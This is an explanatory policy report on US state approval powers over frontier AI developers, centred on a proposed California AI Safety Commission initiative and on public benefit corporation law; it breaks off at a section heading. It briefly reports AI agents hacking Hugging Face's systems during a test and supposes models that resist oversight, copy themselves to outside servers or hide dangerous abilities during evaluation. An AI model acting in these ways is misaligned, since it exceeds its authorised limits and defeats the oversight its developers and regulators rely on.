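# State Regulators with Approval Powers over Frontier AI Developers

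## What approval powers are and where a state could get them

An approval power is a regulator's legal power to decide in advance whether a company may do something. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has this power over new drugs, which manufacturers may not market until the agency approves them. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and campaigners have proposed similar powers over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some of these proposals would give the power to a US state.

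No state's frontier AI legislation has included approval powers so far. The laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In November 2026, the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would still have to enact both powers.

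The federal government already makes some developers delay releases, although Congress has passed no law requiring review of new models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS describes the directive as blocking access for people who are not US citizens, whereas Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, reports that it removed the models from public access altogether. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and delayed the broad launch until it received government approval, which Axios reported on July 8. The Center for American Progress is a critic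 of the administration, but OpenAI's own launch statement confirms the request. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the federal framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A developer can therefore already face a delay with no public rule on what triggers it, what evidence counts or when it ends. A state statute would have to specify these rules.

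### From disclosure to emergency orders

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it goes further, then uses the test data to decide whether it may. Many rules for AI companies involve no such approval. The regulator can dictate how firms test because it can stop them from proceeding, and firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator probably sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. The regulator would have little to judge without required tests, and it needs the veto to do more than collect information. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the decision.

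Several powers fall between a duty to publish and a full veto. The silence default and the burden of proof distinguish them better than their names do. The silence default is what happens if the regulator does nothing. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about frontier AI will often be inconclusive, so the burden may decide more cases than the substantive standard does. The table gives the usual position for each power, from weakest to strongest, though a statute can change any of it.

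| Power | If the regulator does nothing | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company proceeds | The state must prove that the company broke its reporting duties |
| Registration | The company proceeds once it has registered | The state must prove that an unregistered company falls within the law |
| Notice with a waiting period | The company proceeds when the period ends | The regulator must show grounds for a delay |
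| Certification | The company proceeds without the certificate or its benefits | The company must show that it meets the standard |
| Licence | The company may not proceed | The company must show that it meets the conditions |
| Emergency order | The company carries on | The state must show severe and imminent harm |

California currently requires disclosure under SB 53, which makes developers publish safety information and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. Registration would add a list of developers. Neither disclosure nor registration lets an official stop anything in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and much-cited proposal, grouped registration with reporting as ways to give regulators visibility, and treated enforcing safety standards as a separate building block.

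A waiting period temporarily stops a developer from going ahead. One of the California ballot measures filed in December 2025 would have required companies to notify a new commission of each planned "capability expansion", a significant increase in what an AI system can do, how widely people use it or how independently it acts. The commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances, as the California Legislative Analyst's Office explained in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). The effect of such schemes depends heavily on whether they include deemed approval, the rule that a proposal counts as approved if the regulator misses its deadline. An understaffed regulator will let proposals through without proper review if this rule applies, but if it has a licensing power without the rule, its backlog will amount to a moratorium.

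Certification appears less restrictive than a licence because a company can operate without it. The same ballot measure provided for annual certifications that the commission could issue, modify or revoke. California has also enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems for safety and risk. How much a certificate matters depends on what the law attaches to it, which may be lighter supervision or a better position in court. If a company may not act without the certificate, it is a licence, even if the statute calls it a certificate.

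A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful without permission. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for advanced models in a bipartisan framework that Lawfare discussed at the time. OpenAI also advocated licensing that year. Under another California initiative, wilful, unauthorised expansion of AI capabilities would be a felony with up to five years in prison, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. The advocacy group ControlAI has proposed licences for computing power and for applications, with automatic approval where a new submission is substantially similar to an existing licence and adds no significant capability.

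The main difficulty with a licence is deciding what the company must show. A drug company submits extensive trial results, and the FDA knows roughly what to look for, such as liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI fits this model, because nobody can list the possible harms or estimate their probabilities with comparable confidence. If the law required proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt and no accepted test could provide it, the licensing requirement would amount to a ban. A lower standard would avoid this but leave more to the regulator's judgement.

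The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) worries about that judgement, arguing that an AI counterpart to the FDA would probably punish politically disfavoured companies. The objection is strongest against a licence with no deadline for the decision, because a hostile official can block a company by not acting on its application. It is weaker where the regulator must give reasons and defend them in court.

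An emergency order puts that burden on the government. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, proposes one that would let named senior officials halt development, internal use or release with immediate effect. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on an expedited timetable, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Such an order is more drastic than a licence refusal while it lasts, and it can apply to a model already on the market. It is also harder to keep in place, and it depends on officials noticing the danger in time, whereas a company refused a licence remains stopped even if the regulator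 notices nothing.

### What an approval can attach to

Lawmakers also have to choose what the regulator approves. The choice is easy for drugs, because regulation covers the molecule even more than the firm. It is harder for a frontier model, which changes through further training and new tools and may do important work inside the company before any customer sees it. An approval could apply to any of four things.

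- **The company.** The annual certification in the California measure would have rested on the company's plan for protecting the public and workers, so one decision would have covered its operations for a year.
- **A training run.** SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to meet several conditions before it began to train a covered model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* listed among them a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully.
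- **Internal use.** SB 27, which California legislators introduced on December 7, 2026, would for a set period bar the largest developers from using a new or altered model to automate their own frontier AI research. They could still test it and sell access to it.
- **Public release.** The federal government's request that OpenAI hold back the general launch of GPT-5.6 worked at this point.

The examples for training and internal use are fixed rules, not case-by-case permissions, but a legislature could require approval at the same points. SB 27 combines the two approaches. Besides the fixed delay, it would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services limit the deployment of frontier models, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

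The trigger for approval determines which dangers a regulator can address. Requiring approval only at public release does not address harm that a model causes during testing. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over such a case, in which its agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. ARI wants federal rules to cover internal use, arguing that models can cross dangerous capability thresholds inside a company before release.

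Earlier gates also have problems. Before training starts, a regulator has no finished model to test and must rely on plans, predictions and the planned amount of computing power. Internal use is hard to observe from outside, and companies may try to stay below any threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors, but they warn in *Analyzing SB 27* that companies could sidestep the delay by using models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations (the usual count of the arithmetic in a training run), which the bill exempts.

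Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a long-running dispute between two camps. One wants to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, so that developers can experiment without licences. The other wants to put the burden on developers, so that users can adopt the technology more freely. An approval power over training or release fits the second camp's approach. An approval attached to the company is harder to assign to either camp, since it can cover how the firm is run as well as what it builds.

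### Two sources of state authority

The broader legal basis for a state's approval powers is the police power, the state's general authority to make laws that protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Congress has no such general authority and must rely on powers listed in the Constitution, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. States have long used the police power to require permission in advance. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that made it an offence to practise medicine without a certificate from the state board of health.

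A state commission for frontier AI would rest on the same basis, and it could cover companies of any corporate form. The US Constitution and federal law limit this power. Congress can preempt state rules, and a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would preempt state AI laws and give the federal government its own power to block models.

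The attorney general's supervision of charitable assets is much narrower. Whoever holds money or property given for a charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. The state's attorney general enforces this duty because the beneficiaries are usually the public at large and few individuals can sue. California law also requires a charity to notify the attorney general before it disposes of substantially all its assets. A nonprofit that wants to move its work into a for-profit company may therefore need to satisfy the attorney general first, which gives the attorney general room to bargain for lasting commitments. OpenAI came under this power because it began as a nonprofit, but the power does not cover a developer that has never held charitable assets, however dangerous its models may be. An attorney general using this power asks whether assets still serve their charitable purpose, and considers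 model safety only so far as that purpose or a later agreement covers it.

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. They are not charities, although California calls many ordinary charities "nonprofit public benefit corporations". The for-profit form does not by itself give any official the power to approve what the company does.

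### How California voters can make a statute

A state legislature can create an approval power by passing a bill, but in California the governor may veto it, as Newsom did with SB 1047. An initiative statute bypasses both the legislature and the governor because citizens propose it by petition and voters adopt it directly. The legislature cannot later amend the statute without another popular vote, unless the statute allows it to.

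Proponents first file their text with the attorney general and pay $2,000, which they get back if the measure qualifies for the ballot within two years. The text may address only one subject, as Kamal notes in *The long and winding road to the ballot*. After 30 days of public comment, the attorney general writes a title and a summary of at most 100 words for the petition. The Legislative Analyst, who is the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, and the Director of Finance review the measure's likely effect on state and local budgets, but they do not rule on whether it is lawful. In the estimate for the AI commission proposal, the analyst listed the extent to which courts would uphold the measure's provisions as an unknown.

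Proponents may collect signatures only after the state clears a measure for circulation. For 2026 they needed 546,651 from registered voters, equal to five percent of the votes cast for governor in November 2022, and had 180 days to gather them, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). The state cleared the AI commission measure on February 4, and Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* gives April 17 as the suggested date for submitting signatures that counties would verify by random sample. To meet that date and reach the November 2026 ballot, proponents had only 72 days and needed about 7,600 valid signatures a day. A measure that qualifies needs a simple majority of the vote to become an ordinary state statute. The US Constitution and federal preemption limit it just as they would a statute passed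 by the legislature.

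## The proposed California AI Safety Commission

Alexander Oldham, a Bay Area resident with no political campaign experience, wrote Initiative 25-0034, the AI commission measure, on his own. He used chatbots rather than lawyers for the legal drafting, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). He filed the measure on December 1, 2025, and amended it on January 5, 2026. California cleared it for signature gathering in February, and Oldham withdrew it late that month.

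As amended, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) sets up an independent California AI Safety Commission with seven members. Except in emergencies, and possibly under one unclear clause about high-risk changes, the commission can only postpone an expansion, for at most 180 days, and only if the company has no certificate and a certified rival has shown that better safeguards are feasible. This power is narrower than the one CalMatters (2026) described, which would let the commission slow or stop model development if its members suspected a catastrophic risk.

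Oldham takes the justification from pollution law. AI companies profit from automation while workers, taxpayers and communities bear the costs, so the companies should prevent those costs or pay for them. The measure also aims to let companies with good practices advance freely while "ensuring laggards do not outpace leaders". This competitive aim explains most of the approval mechanism, including its oddest results.

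### Which companies it covers

A company must meet three criteria before the commission can regulate it. One is that it does substantial frontier AI research in California, which means having either its main research site or at least 100 people who work primarily on frontier AI in the state. A developer with its main research site in Seattle and 99 such people in California would not be covered, regardless of how capable its models are or how many Californians use them.

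The company must also be large, which means meeting at least two of these six conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of its value or operations
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services
- training that uses more than 10^26 floating-point operations
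- more than 500 employees worldwide in AI work

A start-up can pass the size test with no revenue and no public product. If it has raised $2 billion and spends $600 million a year on research, it meets two of the test's criteria, which is enough to pass.

Finally, the company must develop or control a system above a "frontier capability threshold". The commission sets this threshold by regulation, at the level where AI systems pose a material risk of the harms listed in the measure. Until it does, a system crosses the threshold if it uses more than 10^26 operations in training, works autonomously for more than 48 hours on complex tasks, or passes professional exams in at least three of five fields (law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis). The exam scores must be high enough for a California licence, which is a mistake in the case of financial analysis, because the analysts'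 exam leads to a private credential rather than a state licence.

This interim threshold lasts no more than 150 days after the commission opens. If voters had approved the measure on November 3, 2026, the commission would have had until early May 2027 to open and until the end of September to write its own definition. If it missed the September deadline, the interim threshold would still bind companies that had registered under it, but no threshold would apply to anyone else.

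The commission must review its definition at least once a year, and within 90 days if AI systems show capabilities well beyond those it anticipated. Four commissioners can also call an emergency review. An emergency revision takes effect on publication and lapses after 180 days unless the commission confirms it through ordinary rulemaking. These reviews would keep the threshold more current than a compute figure fixed in statute, but would also let the commission decide how many companies it regulates, although companies can challenge the definition in court. The legislature can strengthen the measure by a two-thirds vote of each house, but needs voters' approval to narrow its coverage or weaken its enforcement.

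A model stops being a covered system once its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are published under a fully open licence, because its developer no longer controls who runs or modifies it. But the decision to publish the weights counts as a capability expansion, so the developer must go through the notice procedure before publishing them.

A company could also avoid the commission's oversight by moving its researchers out of California. The Oldham measure would require 90 days' notice before a company relocates its main research operations, and would let the commission attach conditions to the move. The California Legislative Analyst's Office thought companies might change their research or investment decisions in response to the measure, which would affect tax revenue in ways it could not predict.

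### The harms a company must plan for

Each covered company must keep a protection plan, public except for trade secrets, and update it every year and before each expansion. The plan has to deal with five categories of harm:

- **Workforce displacement** covers lost income and benefits, the costs of changing jobs, and disruption to communities.
- **Safety risks** include physical injury, biosecurity threats, cybersecurity breaches and damage to critical infrastructure.
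- **Loss of human control** means systems that resist oversight, leave their authorised limits or acquire resources on their own.
- **Threats to democratic integrity** include the manipulation of elections, public debate or government decisions.
- **Concentration of power** refers to economic, informational or political power so great that it undermines competition and accountability.

A serious deficiency in any one category can support a delay order. The commission could therefore delay a company with excellent biosecurity because it had done too little for displaced workers, even though the press describes the commission as a catastrophic-risk regulator. The last category is the hardest to apply because it requires companies to "maintain distributed governance", a phrase the measure does not define. It is unclear whether a company with one controlling founder could ever comply.

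The rules on job displacement are more precise. Before requiring a company to pay compensation, the commission must find substantial evidence that jobs in California have been lost or are reasonably certain to be. It must also attribute the losses to the company's own systems or to very similar ones, and charge the company for no more than its share. The commission could probably meet these requirements if an employer dismissed 200 support staff after buying one developer's chatbot. It would struggle to meet them for a slow decline in hiring across an industry that uses models from four developers.

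Companies may prevent these harms, pay for them or offset them in kind. They may provide AI services, such as retraining by an AI tutor, instead of money if the services serve the same purpose. If the commission charges a company for predicted job losses that do not happen within three years, the company gets a refund or credit.

### Who sits on the commission and who pays for it

The governor appoints three of the seven commissioners, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. The attorney general appoints two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Commissioners serve staggered six-year terms and may serve a second term.

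Every commissioner must have expertise in a relevant field, such as AI safety or the economics of technological change, and must sign a public statement promising to put long-term public interests above those of regulated companies. Commissioners can be removed only for cause, and the listed causes include bias in favour of the companies but not bias against them. This does not address the Cato Institute's worry that an AI regulator would punish companies it disliked.

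The conflict rules exclude four groups:

- current employees of, and consultants to, a covered company
- anyone with more than $250,000 invested in a single covered company, not counting diversified funds
- immediate relatives of a covered company's senior decision-makers
- anyone who, in the previous three years, held a senior role at a covered company or received more than $100,000 from such companies in a year

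People who left a covered company earlier may serve if they disclose the job, sell any interest above $50,000 and stay out of that company's cases for two years. Investors with less than $50,000 in a covered company must disclose the holding and stay out of its cases. Oldham seems to have overlooked larger investors who never worked for the company. No rule bars someone with $100,000 in such a developer from serving, and the recusal rule for investors covers only holdings below $50,000.

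For five years after leaving office, a commissioner may not work for a covered company, represent one before the commission or accept more than $10,000 a year from one. Anyone who breaks this rule commits a misdemeanour and forfeits the money. These restrictions guard against commissioners who hope for a job in the industry, but they also shrink a small pool of experts. A senior safety researcher who left a developer in mid-2025 could not join the commission until mid-2028 and, after one full term, could not return to any frontier company until 2039.

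The commission can pay its staff more than the usual state salaries. It can also certify outside evaluators to help with assessments and audits. These evaluators must have relevant expertise, independence from the companies and adequate protection for confidential information. They work under the commission's supervision and do not decide whether an expansion goes ahead. The measure does not specify who pays them, which is important because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer.

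The companies pay for the commission. The initial registration fee is $5 million for a company with more than $1 billion in annual California revenue, $1 million for one with between $100 million and $1 billion, and $250,000 for one with less. This fee counts towards the first annual assessment, which can be up to 0.5 percent of California revenue, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $20 million. At the full rate, the maximum limits the assessment for any company with more than $4 billion in California revenue.

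The California Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Two companies paying the maximum of $20 million each would contribute $40 million, so a few developers could fund the entire commission, and the departure of one could leave it with a budget shortfall. Civil penalties would go into the same fund, which would give the commission a financial reason to impose them. The commission could borrow up to $10 million from the state to get started.

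### What counts as a capability expansion

A company needs to give notice only of a capability expansion. The commission would eventually write its own criteria. Until then, any of seven events counts:

- training or deploying a system with more than 10^26 operations, or with 50 percent more than the company's most capable earlier system, whichever is lower
- improving by 20 percent or more on any of four named benchmarks
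- deploying to more than five million new California users within six months
- entering a sensitive field for the first time, such as healthcare diagnosis, legal advice or weapons
- letting a system operate for more than 24 hours without a human check-in
- enabling any self-modification, self-replication or recursive self-improvement
- removing or materially weakening existing safety measures

Under the compute trigger, a company whose best model used 5 × 10^25 operations must give notice of any run above 7.5 × 10^25, because that figure is 50 percent more than its best model used and is below 10^26. Once a company's best model has used about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, the percentage no longer matters, and every later run above 10^26 triggers the rule, whether or not it advances the company's capabilities. For example, a developer whose best model used 10^27 operations would have to give notice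 of a side project that used 1.1 × 10^26, about a ninth as many.

The word "deploying" is also a problem, because a popular model could use more than 10^26 operations just by answering its users' questions, and Oldham doesn't specify the period over which to count them.

The benchmark trigger has the opposite fault and misses the strongest models. The four benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks), MATH (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (school-level word problems). Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so a model that already scores above about 83 cannot improve by the 20 percent needed to set off the trigger. If 20 percent means 20 percentage points, the limit is 80. Leading models had passed both limits on all four benchmarks before Oldham filed, so this trigger would have caught only developers that were catching up.

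The commission may designate successor benchmarks, but the rule would be far too sensitive on a hard new test, because a rise in score from 5 to 6 percent is also a 20 percent improvement. Timing is also a problem, because a company has to give notice before the expansion but usually learns from the test that a model has improved.

The trigger for recursive self-improvement has no minimum size and no definition. Read broadly, it covers a company that lets a model write some of the code for its successor. Such a company may be able to use an exemption for minor changes, which applies if the company reasonably determines in writing that an action does not materially increase the risk in any category. The commission can audit these decisions later, but an error counts as a violation only if the company acted in bad faith. Developers would thus make the first decision about which of their changes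 the commission sees.

### From notice to delay order

The procedure depends mainly on whether the company has a certificate. The commission reviews each company's protection plan and issues a one-year certificate if the plan meets "demonstrated best practices" in every harm category. A practice qualifies if at least one frontier company has successfully implemented it and it is feasible for companies of comparable scale. The commission must publish these practices at least once a year. It can also publish safe harbours, specific methods that automatically count as compliance.

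| Type of expansion | Notice | What the commission can do | If the commission does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a certified company | 14 days | Issue an emergency order | The company proceeds |
| By an uncertified company | 45 days | Object, or delay for up to 180 days after making four findings | The company proceeds |
| Lower risk, under commission rules | Shorter review, set by regulation | Object within 30 days | The company proceeds |
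| High risk, under commission rules | Set by regulation | Require approval in advance | Unclear |
| Minor, by the company's own written determination | None | Audit the determination later | The company proceeds |

A certified company files a short notice 14 days before an expansion and may then proceed unless the commission issues an emergency order. The commission cannot realistically revoke the certificate in that time, because revocation normally requires a finding of material noncompliance, written notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Changing the certificate's conditions requires 30 days' notice. The certificate therefore works as advance permission for a year of expansions that the commission has not seen. A company certified in January could start training a model ten times larger in June after updating its protection plan, without waiting for anyone to approve the update.

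An uncertified company must file a notice 45 days before an expansion. The notice describes the expansion, assesses the possible harms and commits the company to measures against them. The commission may then prepare its own harm assessment, but must show the company a draft and allow 15 days for a reply. If the commission takes 20 days to write the draft, the reply may arrive on day 35. The commission then has ten days to consider the reply, finish the assessment and decide, which is very little time for a new model that outsiders have never tested.

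To issue a delay order, the commission must make four written findings:

1. The protection plan falls materially short in one or more harm categories.
2. A certified company has shown that companies of similar size could do better.
3. The shortfall creates a material risk of harm.
4. Without a delay, the company would get ahead of certified competitors that have better protections.

A delay order must identify the deficiency, the certified company whose practices show that a remedy is feasible, and the steps required. The order can last no more than 180 days, so if the commission issues it on day 45, the company waits at most 225 days from its original notice. The company can end the delay sooner by showing that it has fixed the problem, and the commission must act on that evidence within 30 days. The company can also seek expedited review in court. The measure does not authorize the commission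 to extend a delay order, so a company that fixes nothing can apparently proceed when the order expires. It is unclear whether the commission could then issue a second order over the same expansion.

The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the official summary for the petition, describes this power as authority to "limit expansion of AI system capabilities if company's safety plan is inadequate". That covers the first finding but omits the comparison with a rival and the time limit. People who read only the summary before signing would have expected a stronger regulator than the petition proposed.

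The effect of an objection without a delay order is also unclear. The 45-day rule lets an expansion proceed if the commission "does not object", which implies that an objection alone can stop it. An objection must rest on a finished harm assessment, but the four findings and the 180-day limit apply only to delay orders. If an objection alone could stop an expansion, the commission could avoid both restrictions by objecting instead of ordering a delay. A court would probably treat an objection as a step towards a delay order, because the restrictions would otherwise have little purpose.

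### When no company is safe enough

Comparing a developer with a certified rival sets a feasible standard, since another company already meets it. The commission has to compare practices rather than decide how safe is safe enough. The design also rewards a developer for adopting an expensive safeguard first, because the commission may hold back its rivals until they adopt it too.

The drawback is that the commission cannot act on a danger that every company shares. Suppose no developer can reliably detect a model that hides dangerous abilities during testing. No developer has then demonstrated a better practice, so the commission cannot make the second finding. Oldham confirms that the commission may not delay any company for a deficiency in an area where no company has demonstrated superior practices. All of them can proceed to more capable models unless the evidence is strong enough for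 an emergency order. The power to delay is therefore weakest where safety research has made the least progress. Developers would also have a reason not to be the first to adopt a costly safeguard if each expected the others to hold back.

A separate clause forbids delay orders that would hold up every frontier company. It adds little, because a delay order already requires a certified company for comparison, and the commission cannot issue one against a certified company.

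The comparison can also fail when good practices do exist, because a certificate requires best practice in all five categories. If company A has the best security in the industry but does little for displaced workers, and company B has an excellent programme for workers but poor security, neither qualifies. If no other company qualifies either, the commission cannot delay anyone, even though A has shown that B's security could be much better. The commission would have the same problem in its first months, before it had certified any company.

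The fourth finding also excludes companies that are catching up to a rival. Suppose company C has weak protection against biological misuse and wants to train a model as capable as one that a certified rival released a year ago. The commission could not make the finding, because the test protects the leader's competitive position and C would not be advancing ahead. But C's model could be just as dangerous, since it could help someone make a pathogen as well as the rival's could, and with fewer safeguards.

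### Emergency orders

Emergency orders avoid most of these limits. They can apply to a certified company or to several companies at once, and they require no comparison with a rival. To issue one, the commission needs substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of required safety controls.

The order takes effect immediately and expires within 14 days. To extend it for up to 60 days, the commission must hold an evidentiary hearing and issue written findings. The maximum is either 60 or 74 days, because it is unclear whether the 60 days include the first 14. A company can ask for an initial court hearing within 72 hours of filing a challenge, but it has to start the case itself. Under ARI's federal proposal, the government would instead have to go to court within 72 hours or lose the order.

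The interim definition of catastrophic harm is demanding. It requires evidence that AI activity has directly caused, or is imminently likely to cause, one of the following:

- the deaths of at least ten people
- injuries that put at least 100 people in hospital
- infrastructure damage that cuts off essential services to more than 100,000 Californians for over 24 hours
- a compromise of the state's election systems that affects vote counting, voter registration or certification

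A system operating outside human control also qualifies as catastrophic harm, but only if it poses an imminent risk of one of these events. The commission can issue an emergency order for imminent loss of control alone, without meeting a casualty threshold, but a company can challenge any emergency order for lack of substantial evidence of catastrophic harm. If the commission caught a model copying itself to outside servers, it could issue an order immediately but might lose in court because it could not show that the copying was likely to cause deaths or blackouts.

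Oldham does not list what an emergency order can require. Such an order can clearly stop a planned expansion. It is less certain that one can shut down a model already in use, although the provision for orders "taking immediate effect" is broad enough to support that reading.

### What defiance would cost

A company that expands in violation of a delay or emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to 20 percent of its California revenue during the violation. A company with $5 billion in annual California revenue would take in about $822 million there during a 60-day violation, so its maximum penalty would be about $164 million. A whistleblower who supplied the original information would receive between 15 and 25 percent of the amount collected, or roughly $25 million to $41 million if the maximum penalty were collected.

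Revenue is a poor measure of harm when the violation is a training run. A company that sells nothing in California while training a forbidden model owes nothing under the 20 percent rule. The commission could instead try to impose the general penalty of up to $50 million for other violations.

Other penalties are poorly coordinated. Material misrepresentation carries a penalty of up to 10 percent of California revenue over an unspecified period. If that period is a year, the company in the example could pay $500 million for misleading the commission, three times the maximum for defying it for 60 days. Failure to file a required report costs up to $50,000 a day, while a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day. Such a company might choose to risk the daily fine rather than file an expansion notice, unless the commission treated the omission as one of the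 more serious violations.

Executives who knowingly authorise or fail to prevent a violation can personally owe up to $1 million each time and lose their pay for the period. The same rule applies to directors and anyone who owns more than five percent of the company. Prison terms of two to six years apply to wilful false statements, destruction of evidence, and expansions that violate an emergency order and create a substantial risk of catastrophic harm. Violating an ordinary delay order is not a crime.

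In addition to the commission's enforcement, California residents, employees of the companies and public-interest organisations could sue to stop a continuing violation, after giving the company 30 days to correct it.

### Deemed approval and the remains of a licence

The measure protects companies from a slow commission in several overlapping ways. If the commission issues no objection, delay order or request for information in time, the expansion is "deemed approved". The company can also ask a Sacramento court to declare it approved. This route is oddly weaker than the first, because the court can refuse if the commission had good cause for missing its deadline. A request for more information prevents deemed approval and doesn't start a new deadline, so the commission could gain time by asking questions on day 44. However, the measure bans delay through excessive requests, and the company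 could complain to the court.

These protections conflict with the commission's authority to create a category of "high-risk" expansions that need its prior approval. If the commission's silence counts as approval, the requirement is only another waiting period. If it counts as refusal, the commission has a licensing power that neither the four findings nor the 180-day limit clearly restricts. The conflict is worse for certified companies because the measure allows them to expand after 14 days' notice unless there is an emergency.

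The two provisions can be reconciled for uncertified companies. The commission would have 45 days to approve or refuse a high-risk expansion, and would lose the power to refuse if it missed the deadline. But the grounds for refusal would still be missing. A commission that wanted a real veto would try to supply those grounds by regulation, and a developer could argue strongly that a regulation cannot remove limits that voters had put in the statute.

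The December filing may explain the conflict. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025), written before the amendment, describes a commission with power to license AI companies and to "process or deny" capability expansions. Ballotpedia's page on the initiative, which cites the December text, refers to "capability licenses". The amended version replaces licenses with certificates, and its list of powers includes "approve, condition, or delay" but not "deny". Its scattered references to approval, including the high-risk category, seem to be left over from the earlier version.

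The purpose of the protection plan changed too. The December version was meant to ensure that displaced workers and the public benefited from AI, and Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules* reported that workers would share in the companies' benefits. The January text replaces profit-sharing with compensation for harm, and forbids the commission from imposing obligations unconnected to harm that a company's systems cause. Under the amended version, a developer whose AI became very profitable without displacing anyone in California would owe workers nothing.

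## Public benefit corporations and the attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California already had some power over OpenAI because it began as a charity, whereas the commission in Oldham's measure would have needed a new statute. They used that power in October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation. In return for not objecting, they obtained commitments about who controls the company and how it handles safety.

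### What the status requires

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter does not assign weights to these. A decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. If a board read its safety team's warnings about a model but released the model anyway because it expected large gains for users and investors, a court would probably uphold the decision, even if the judge would have made a different one.

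The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticised its restructuring. At that valuation, 2 percent is worth about $17 billion. If OpenAI goes public, which its finance chief has told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner, the threshold will drop to $2 million.

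Directors owe no duty to anyone based on that person's interest in the public benefit, so members of the public cannot sue them for neglecting it. A person harmed by a model may still have ordinary claims, such as negligence. The statute also does not give any state agency the job of checking whether the company pursues its benefit.

A company drops public benefit corporation status by amending its charter. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for some changes (Association of American Law Schools 2021, appendix). The current statute has no special rule, so an amendment usually needs only the board's approval and a majority of the voting shares.

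California's equivalent, the benefit corporation, is stricter on several points. Under the California Legislature's *Benefit corporations* (2011), the company must pursue a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole, assessed against a third-party standard. Its directors must consider workers, customers, communities and the environment, but need not put any of them first. Section 14630 of the California Corporations Code requires the company to send every shareholder an annual report, in which the board must state whether the company failed to pursue its purpose. Dropping benefit corporation status requires two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, and shareholders who disagree can make the company buy their shares at fair market value.

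Any shareholder of a California benefit corporation can sue on its behalf. Section 14623 of the California Corporations Code extends this right to directors, owners of 5 percent of a parent company, and anyone else named in the company's articles or bylaws. A developer could therefore give a safety group the right to sue, but no law requires it to. The company owes no damages for failing to create a public benefit, and the intended beneficiaries have no claim of their own. California also has social purpose corporations, which can choose narrower purposes but also have no regulator.

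### Which developers have it

The California rules matter little for the leading developers, because the law of the state where a company is incorporated generally governs its directors' duties. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, are both incorporated in Delaware. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, but the change drew little public notice for more than a year. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is an ordinary corporation, as are Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google.

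Developers can thus choose whether to have the status. This would be a problem for any law that used the status to determine which companies to regulate, as one of the California ballot measures would have done.

### Why OpenAI needed the attorneys general

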